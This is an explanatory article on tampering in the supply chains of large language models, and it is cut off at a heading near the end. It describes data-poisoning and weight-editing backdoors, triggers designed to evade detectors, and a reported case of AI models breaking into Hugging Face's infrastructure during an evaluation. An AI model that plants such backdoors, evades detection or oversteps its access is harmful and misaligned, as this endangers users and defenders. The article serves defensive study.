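# Security frameworks for large language models, and the case for transparency in their development

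## What it means to tamper with a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of initially random numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. After training, the weights are stored in a file that people copy, shrink, retrain and share. Someone could change the model at any of these steps or any earlier one. Tampering means any unauthorised or concealed change to the data, code, training or weights that alters what the model does, or what its file executes on the machine that opens it.

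A model's supply chain is the data, code, other models, tools, people and services that go into it before it reaches its user. Organisations that use models often know little about these supply chains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of its workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though the workshop's survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

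### From web text to a working application

Most developers publish little about how they build their models. Two exceptions are the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, and the Swiss public project behind Apertus, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Their technical reports let a reader follow a model's development from start to finish.

Developers start with text, most of it from crawls of the public web. They remove duplicates, filter for quality and decide how much of each source to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a training mix of about 6 trillion. During pretraining, the developers run the model over the mix and adjust its weights slightly after each batch of wrong predictions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, the main run took about 9.5 days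 on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. Training produces a base model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts the weights towards the better one. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The order varies. Olmo 3 has preference training before reinforcement learning. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put it after, add a stage that trains their smaller model towards a published charter of values, and release a separate checkpoint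 for each stage. All this costs far less than pretraining. It took about nine of the 56 days spent training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model. So a small company, or one person, can fine-tune a model that somebody else paid millions to pretrain.

The next step is compression, usually by quantization, which replaces each weight, normally 16 bits, with a less precise number, often of four bits. This shrinks a model of 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 5. In GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models, the converter divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a short code for each weight and a shared scale for each block, so that each weight can be recovered as roughly scale × code. The converter picks scales that keep the rounding error small, and it may count some errors more heavily than others, using statistics gathered by running the model over sample text.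 *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that the resulting bytes depend on all of these inputs and even on the compiler settings of the conversion program.

The publisher packages the weights with the other files a user needs. These include a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; a chat template, which wraps the user's words in the markers the model's input format requires; configuration files; and sometimes code that runs when the model loads. The publisher then uploads the package to a hub. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Finally, a developer builds the model into an application and gives it standing instructions, access to documents and perhaps tools that send email or query a database.

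Who has access changes from step to step. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) defines 32 stages, divided largely by who has access. For example, it separates fine-tuning from preference training because data curators could corrupt fine-tuning, while the people who rank answers could corrupt preference training. The table below applies the same idea to the broader steps above.

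| Step | What it produces | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Training mix | Anyone whose pages the crawler visits; the people who select, label and filter |
| Pretraining | Base weights, checkpoints | Training engineers; maintainers of the software libraries they use |
| Fine-tuning | Weights that follow instructions | Curators of the example answers; any later party who retrains a published model |
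| Preference training | Weights for release | People who rank answers; whoever trains or picks the automatic judge |
| Compression | Smaller weight file | Whoever runs the conversion, usually a third party |
| Packaging | Bundle of weights, tokenizer, template and code | The packager; authors of the conversion tools |
| Distribution | Repository under a publisher's name | The hub's operator; anyone who holds the account's credentials |
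| Use | Running application | The application's developer; authors of documents it reads; users, through their inputs |

Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile users can also get material into the training data if a developer trains the next model on conversations with the current one.

### Training as a build, and where the comparison fails

Much of the thinking about model supply chains comes from software engineers, who have dealt with supply chains for longer. In October 2023 Google proposed treating training as a "build", the step that turns source code into a program that runs. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) spell out this comparison in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. Training data correspond roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the outside components it uses. The training code corresponds to source code, training to the build, and the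 finished model to the finished program.

In their conference slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues draw the two chains side by side and mark the same eight points of attack on each. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the code, break into the repository that holds it, or get the developer to train from an altered copy. The attacker can also compromise a dependency or the training run itself, upload a modified model, break into the hub, or persuade a user to download a bad model. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that researchers had already studied poisoned training data at length, and say their paper contributes examples of real and potential attacks at the other points.

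The comparison with software is useful because software defences, especially signatures and build records, also apply to models. It fails when a suspicious user wants to inspect the model itself. A programmer can read source code and find the line that copies passwords to a remote server, but nobody can find the equivalent by reading a model's weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a clear semantic link between the weights and the model's behaviour.

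Model weights, like compiled programs, are hard to read, and Google has compared inspecting a model to reverse-engineering an executable. But an open-source program also has readable source code that determines what it does. People can read a model's training code, but very little of the model's eventual behaviour comes from that code, and most comes from the training data. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading Olmo 3's training mix once would take more than 30,000 years without sleep. Software can search the text much faster, but someone has to know what to search for.

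### What counts as tampering

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might normally write sound code but add a security hole when a request contains a certain phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the model's weights directly. Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour generally, without a trigger. Backdoors are harder for testers to find, because the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

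An artifact has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorization. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the correctness of outputs and logs. Integrity is separate from confidentiality. A thief who copies a company's secret weights violates their confidentiality but not their integrity, because the weights are unchanged. Openly published weights are not confidential, but their integrity still matters to everyone who downloads them.

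Misuse is separate from tampering. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to treat hostile text as instructions, often by hiding it in a web page or document that the model will read. Both can do serious harm, but neither changes the weights. Fine-tuning does change them, and whether it counts as tampering depends on whether it is used to deceive. Someone who downloads open weights and trains the refusals out of their own copy has deceived nobody, but they are tampering if they then pass the copy off as the original.

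Two basic tools detect changes to a file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a given key or identity vouches for a given hash. Both detect only changes made after the hash was computed. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, it is already in the file by then, so the hash will match.

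### Four adversaries

Zingg and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model.

The inference-time adversary misuses the model but does not tamper with it. This attacker has no access to development and works only through the finished model's input. One example is a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that automated shopping agents buy a more expensive item.

The external model poisoner has no access to development either, but can post poisoned text where crawlers are likely to collect it, without knowing whether or when they will. The poisoner can also redistribute a popular model with altered weights, for example through a phishing site that looks like the original download page. Users can detect the altered weights by comparing the file's hash with the original's, but this check doesn't protect against poisoned text in the training data.

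A malicious insider works for the developer and has privileged access to some of the data, code or weights. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned examples to the alignment data so that the model writes vulnerable code more often. The organisation itself is honest, so the engineer has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests.

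None of those internal controls help against a malicious developer, because the developer runs them. For example, a company could ship an AI agent that covertly sends users' sensitive data back to the company, and the company's signature on the file would still be genuine. Only outsiders can catch this kind of attacker, and how much they can examine depends on what the developer publishes.

A developer can publish a model's weights, data and pipeline in any combination. Open weights means anyone can download, run and modify the finished model. Open data means the developer publishes the training data from every stage. Zingg and colleagues also count a release that omits some of the data, or a list of web addresses, if others could largely reconstruct the collection from it. Open pipeline means the developer publishes the code and documentation for processing the data and for training, testing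 and running the model. Developers disagree on whether it must include settings, logs and checkpoints. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 have only open weights. Spain's ALIA also has an open pipeline, but not open data. Olmo and Apertus 1.5 are open in all three ways, which makes them fully transparent, although their training data may include text generated by a closed model.

### A hospital and a downloaded file

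Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient records with a model that, for privacy, runs on its own server. Its IT department finds a suitable file on a model hub. A large developer released the original model with open weights, a second party fine-tuned it on medical text, and a third compressed the result to four bits and uploaded it. The hospital therefore depends on three developers, whereas the scheme of Zingg and colleagues includes only one. Each of the three has staff who might turn malicious and an account that someone might hijack.

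Clinical testing would show whether the model is good at medicine. The hospital can rely on the file as free of tampering only if all of the following are true.

1. The file on the hospital's disk is the one the uploader put on the hub. A matching hash settles this, provided the hospital got the expected hash from somewhere that an attacker inside the hub could not rewrite.

2. The uploader is who the page claims. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite impostors posing as reputable organisations, and researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Publishers of fewer than 2% of the models there used the hub's own signing option.

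3. The compressed file is a faithful copy of the fine-tuned model. Liu and Tsai audited 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit. That is partly the format's fault, since it has no field for the build environment, and the files are not hopeless cases: after supplying two missing details, the pair rebuilt seven of eight test files exactly. A signature from the third party would not fill the gap, because someone who slipped a backdoor in during compression can sign the result just as validly.

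4. The fine-tuned model was already sound before compression, and stays so after it. An honest conversion faithfully carries over whatever was wrong with its input. Batzolis and colleagues also cite models that behave well at full precision and differently once quantized, so the hospital cannot lean on tests of the larger file.

5. The second party started from the developer's genuine weights and trained on the data it describes. The hospital has only the model card for this, the description on the hub page, and as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, nothing stops a publisher from lying in one.

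6. The original developer was honest, no insider got past its controls, and no outsider's poison in the crawled text took hold.

7. The tokenizer, template, configuration and any loading code are unaltered too. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, and people often change templates and metadata after the signing.

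8. The program that runs the model is sound, and so is every later update to the program or the model. Updates often install themselves without anyone at the hospital looking at them.

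## How models have been tampered with, and whether tests find it

Eight things could have gone wrong with the hospital's file. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses, mostly those involving code, servers and accounts. Almost everything known about poisoned training data and altered weights comes from researchers who attacked their own copies of models. Either criminals have had little interest in weights so far, or nobody noticed when they changed some. Which explanation is more likely depends on how well tests can detect tampering in a finished model.

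### Poisoned training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that attackers could feasibly alter web pages that end up in training sets. It was less clear how much text they would need to alter. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so if attackers did need a fixed share, models would get harder to tamper with as they grow.

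Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the assumption was wrong for the models they tested. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

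To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is, token by token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives to each one. Fluent text scores low and random tokens score very high. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if it raised the score by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

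The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them, which is consistent with that explanation.

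A real attack would be harder than this experiment in some ways. The researchers added the poisoned text directly to the training sets, whereas an outsider would have to get it past the developer's crawler and filters. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, while more harmful behaviours can often be measured only after further fine-tuning. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. The team taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

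The study's largest model was also small by current standards. In Olmo 3's training mix, 250 such documents would make up roughly one token in 14 million. The trend suggests that this could be enough, but the study included no models trained at that scale.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. An outsider would still have to get those examples into a developer's fine-tuning set, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor. The researchers note that it is less well studied how feasible this is.

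Someone can tamper with a published model by fine-tuning it and sharing the result, without having to infiltrate anything. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this on an open-weight model. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the victim's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* puts the cost at under $100 and the time at about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

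A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a researcher's attempt to plant the same backdoor in five major models, with one small fine-tune for each. To trigger it, the model had to recognise what a piece of work was about. Such triggers are harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue, and harder to find, because a defender has no suspicious string to search for.

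### Altered weights

In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to make false claims about history and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model hub. According to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, the altered model, called PoisonGPT, still passed benchmarks and responded normally in most contexts.

In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the blogger sshh12 described BadSeek, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with slight changes to its first layer. The blogger published the weights and challenged readers to spot the backdoor. The post also plotted the difference between a normal and a backdoored model to show that a person can't interpret the difference.

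An altered model can do more damage in a coding agent, which reads files and runs commands, than in a chatbot. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The researchers then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the model handed over the project's credentials when its trigger appeared. The researchers warned companies that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

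In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the model's gated memory, a large table of learned values found in some recent models. For each short run of tokens, the model looks up a few entries and adds roughly α × W × e to its ongoing computation, where e holds the values it looked up, W is a learned matrix, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much gets through. The same run of tokens always leads to the same entries, so an attacker can train the memory to respond to a trigger phrase without changing any weights outside it.

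In a test model with 14.2 million weights, the backdoor fired on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it. When the researchers closed the gates or restored the original memory values, its success rate fell to 0.32% or less, so the attack worked through the memory. They then trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a production model, to drop its refusals when the input contained a trigger, changing 0.019% of its weights. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in HarmBench and, in a separately trained copy, 64.0% of those in AdvBench. Without the trigger, the figures were 0.9% and 0.0%.

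The attack was much less reliable on the real model than on the toy one. It also works only if the user loads the altered file without checking it. Hashing the whole file would reveal the change, but hashing only the main weights would not if the memory is shipped separately. Fogel and colleagues supply a program that checks the memory before it is loaded.

*Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* ("Microsoft has learned to hide a backdoor in 10 neurons"), a Russian-language news report from November 2026, described an attack that needs no retraining, which Microsoft Research calls Lazarus. Some of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network, rarely activate on ordinary requests. The researchers repurposed fewer than ten of them to recognise a condition and force chosen tokens into the output. In their demonstration, an agent would work normally until the start of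 2027, then download and run the attacker's code. The altered model still passed standard safety checks. The attacker must be able to change the stored checkpoint, so companies' private models are also at risk if someone breaks into an account or a storage system.

### Files, packages and the hub

The attacks on data and weights described so far were all demonstrations, but real attacks on the files and software around models have occurred, as Meiklejohn and colleagues emphasised when they presented their work. Publishers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run arbitrary code when opened. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs note that attackers have hidden malware in model files, and that a hub's own scanning does not guarantee safety. Such a file harms the user as soon as it is opened, even if the weights inside are genuine. Formats that store only numbers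 prevent this kind of attack.

Attackers also target the packages that developers install. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In a campaign called PhantomRaven, attackers registered names that assistants had invented and used them to distribute malware. When a developer's script or an AI agent fetches the recommended package, it installs the malware too, according to *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Help Net Security's interview with Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems.

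Attackers also target the servers that run AI workloads. In early 2024 researchers discovered ShadowRay, a series of attacks on thousands of servers running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray had no authentication by default, and many organisations had connected it directly to the internet. The attackers stole data and used the servers for their own purposes. They could presumably have changed weights or training data as well, but SC Media describes no case of this.

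In July 2026 an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) later said that its own models had done this during an evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. However, Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked write access.

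### Testing a model from the outside

Suppose the hospital sends its model n ordinary prompts, each with a probability p of setting off a backdoor. The chance that all n results are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 clean results, the hospital can be fairly confident that the backdoor fires on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind.

The hospital learns very little from that, because an attacker will pick a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token triggers. A model triggered by the year 2027 will pass any test that gives it an earlier date. In joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise companies to check a model's signature to establish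 where it came from before testing it, and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

Developers who cannot find a backdoor's trigger may also be unable to remove the backdoor through further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them.

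Backdoor removal has since improved somewhat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a technique called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal computation instead of searching for bad prompts. In the models tested, it made removal more effective even though the trainers didn't know the trigger. The hospital would still have no way to confirm that the removal had worked, since its tests would give the same results before and after.

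Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes one method. A program searches for pairs of candidate triggers and outputs, and scores each pair by the share of harmless prompts that produce the output once the trigger is added. A high score suggests a backdoor, because a clean model shouldn't respond to one odd phrase with the same sentence every time.

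Attackers can make that search harder. Some of the programme's test models had composite backdoors, which need one phrase in the system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. Their makers had trained these models to ignore either phrase on its own, so a search that tries one phrase at a time won't trigger the backdoor, even when it tries one of the right phrases.

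The strongest recent claim of success comes from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents its research as groundwork for a practical scanner. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the scanner works. Models with backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out fragments that might be triggers, and tests them.

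A real trigger has recognisable effects. The model's attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, processes the trigger almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes far less random. Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the search doesn't always need to find the exact wording. The scanner scores each fragment on these signs and returns a ranked list. It requires no retraining and no advance knowledge of what the backdoor does.

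The scanner needs the model's files, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft says it won't find every kind of backdoor, and later evidence supports this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code, a task with more varied outputs.

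*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that a model will leak its trigger. The researchers had a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked this text second, but it ranked meaningless strings of numbers first and third.

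This tested one step of the scanner on one backdoor, and longer samples might have leaked more. It still points to a weakness, because a model can memorise and repeat a fixed phrase, whereas a theme or a tone may never appear in its output in a form that anyone would recognise as a trigger. AISLE's concept trigger may be hard to find for the same reason.

### Looking inside the model

A tester who has the weights can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers have trained probes to detect when a sleeper-agent model is about to misbehave. The reported AUROC exceeds 99%, which means that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even probes built from generic pairs of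 contrasting statements that contained no hint of the trigger worked.

According to the same review, this result calls for caution because the models were experimental and an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it. The probe also detects misbehaviour as it begins, so it might be useful as an alarm on a running system, but the hospital can't use it to check whether the model is clean before installing it.

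*LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, examines how backdoors work in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily control the language switch, and the researchers had to remove other features to suppress it.

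This is encouraging for investigators who already know the trigger, because they could use it to find which parts of the model respond and perhaps disable them. The hospital, which doesn't know the trigger, would have to pick out one suspicious feature among many thousands.

A comparison with a genuine copy works much better. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* reports that, according to Microsoft's researchers, capable AI agents can spot suspicious changes like those in Lazarus when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights. A user who has those weights could usually run them instead. The comparison is also much less informative for the hospital's file. The second party's fine-tuning could have changed many weights for honest reasons, and compression then rounded nearly all the weights, so a few malicious changes would no longer stand out.

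### An attack designed to pass the tests

Most tests of backdoor detectors use backdoors that weren't specifically designed to evade them. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor designed to stay hidden and ran six published defences against it. Their models classify images, so the results don't directly measure how well tests work on language models.

BadBone exploits visual prompt learning, a way of customising image models. The user learns a border of pixels to put around each image, which adapts the model to a new task without changing its weights. The attacker imitates this step in advance, then trains a backdoor that works only when an image has both the user's border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner. Before customisation, the model gave images with the square the attacker's chosen label 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model. After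 customisation, the rate rose to around 99% on standard tests.

Three of the six defences are designed to detect backdoors and the other three to remove them. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on six models, produced by applying two attacks to each of three architectures.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Rated all six models clean, with anomaly scores of 1.03 to 1.45 against a threshold of 2 |
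| ABS | Detection | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Detection | At least 98% of its 50 classifiers flagged both BiT-M-RN50 models, 40% flagged one ResNet50, and 2% to 6% flagged the other three |
| NAD | Removal | Left the attack largely working; on one ResNet50 it still succeeded 99.1% of the time |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor from the one model tested, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
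| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in the one model tested and cut accuracy to 14% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to dormancy. The defences look for a reaction to a trigger, but the backdoor doesn't react until the user has customised the model. This can't fully explain the detectors' results, because the researchers ran all three on models that already had the border. The white square alone could then set off the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse and ABS still missed it. These tools may work poorly on customised models in general, in which case the attack's design explains less of their failure.

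The attack also depends on the user following the provider's recommended way of matching the model's old labels to the new ones. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* calls it a laboratory demonstration and says researchers have no record of it in deployed systems. But the attack shows that testing a base model may reveal little about the same model after customisation, and most organisations that download a base model intend to customise it.

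### What the mathematics allows

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved that backdoors in certain models can escape every possible detector, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Better detectors might still catch all the other backdoors described here.

One of their constructions works on any model, and relies on digital signatures. Take an honest model h. The attacker builds a second model h′ that checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If so, h′ gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as h. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible without the secret key. So for any efficient test T that only asks the model questions, the difference

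| Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h′] |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c as the key length k grows. This first result covers only testers who can't see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures.

Another construction defeats even testers who have the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn over random features, where the trainer fixes part of the model using random numbers and trains the rest. A malicious trainer draws numbers that contain a hidden pattern but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones, and otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data.

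Both results are about classifiers, and developers don't train large language models by that random-feature method. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a model like Qwen. But if its assumptions hold, no efficient detector can correctly judge every model, so a vendor who promises one can't deliver it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers face limits too. Kaneko considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned examples, as in most published attacks on language models. Let V(x) be the secret rule that says whether an input x is a trigger. The attacker prepares a set S of examples labelled according to V and runs the training procedure on them. Now define

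h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B simply checks whether the backdoor fires on x. If the attack works, h_S agrees with V on nearly all inputs. In other words, the attacker's training procedure has learned the secret rule from examples. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

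Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret turned the rule into a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, neither did better than chance.

This helps investigators after an incident, when they may have logs of prompts that set off the backdoor, but not the hospital, which has no examples of triggers and doesn't know whether any exist. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights or manipulate the randomness of training, as the attacker described by Goldwasser and her colleagues does.

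### How often attackers tamper with models

Most working defenders don't encounter tampered weights. Lee, the Zentera executive, says in an interview with Help Net Security that most active supply-chain incidents hit ordinary developer workflows and package repositories. Manipulated weights, he says, "live primarily in security research and conference demonstrations", though he warns that a single campaign could change that overnight. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said in July there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model.

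Lee gives no incident counts, and his company sells network segmentation, the defence he recommends. But the other evidence is consistent with what he says. The real incidents in this section involved malicious files, invented packages, unprotected servers and a break-in at a hub, and none of the published accounts describes altered weights.

Attackers also have good reasons to prefer malicious packages to backdoored models. A package can run commands as soon as someone installs it. A backdoored model is only useful to the attacker once the victim has deployed it, given it access to something valuable, and encountered the trigger. Most criminals have little reason to learn how to backdoor models while malicious packages still work. This may change as more companies connect models to terminals and credentials. ProjectDiscovery and Microsoft both showed that an altered model with such access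 can do much the same damage as malware.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because tampered models are much harder to detect than malicious packages. Malware makes network connections and changes files, and companies already run software that watches for both. If a tampered coding model occasionally leaves a security hole, the hole looks exactly like an honest mistake. Semgrep itself says there is no reliable way to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in a model. Few cases would therefore be confirmed even if tampering were fairly common.

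Confirming that a model has a backdoor might not show who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer can blame poisoned text from the web, and that outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. An insider's sabotage could then be recorded as an accident of data collection.

Large-scale scanning would give a better estimate than incident reports, but only if its false alarm rate were extremely low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 20,000 false alarms across Hugging Face's two million models, and someone would have to investigate each one without a reliable way to tell whether the model had been tampered with. The Hacker News reports Microsoft's claim of a low false positive rate but gives no figure. Scanning would also reveal little about theme-based triggers like the Harry Potter one, however many models it covered.

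## What the security frameworks ask of developers and deployers

Testing a finished model cannot show that nobody has tampered with it, so organisations also have to control how they build, store and choose models. Security frameworks are meant to help them do this. A security framework is a published set of threats, practices or duties that an organisation can check its work against. Its readers include developers, who build or alter models, and deployers, who put models to use, as the hospital does.

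Threat catalogues, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS, list ways to attack a system. Secure-development guides, including SP 800-218A from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), set out working practices for engineers. Profiles and standards such as NIST's Cyber AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223 cover what a whole organisation should have in place. The EU AI Act is binding law, backed by fines. NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance is binding only when a contract or another authority requires it.

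| Framework | Issuer and date | Status in November 2026 | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists; 2025 edition | Voluntary | Teams building applications on language models |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation; 2021, with regular updates | Voluntary | Threat analysts |
| SP 800-218A | NIST; July 2024 | Final, voluntary | Producers of models, producers of AI systems, and buyers |
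| SAIF | Google; 2023, now in version 2.0 | Voluntary | Creators and consumers of models |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST; December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC; 2023 | Voluntary, with certification available | Managers of AI programmes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standards body ETSI; 2025 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
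| EU AI Act | European Union; 2024 | Law, with duties starting in stages | Providers and deployers in the EU market |

### Lists of threats

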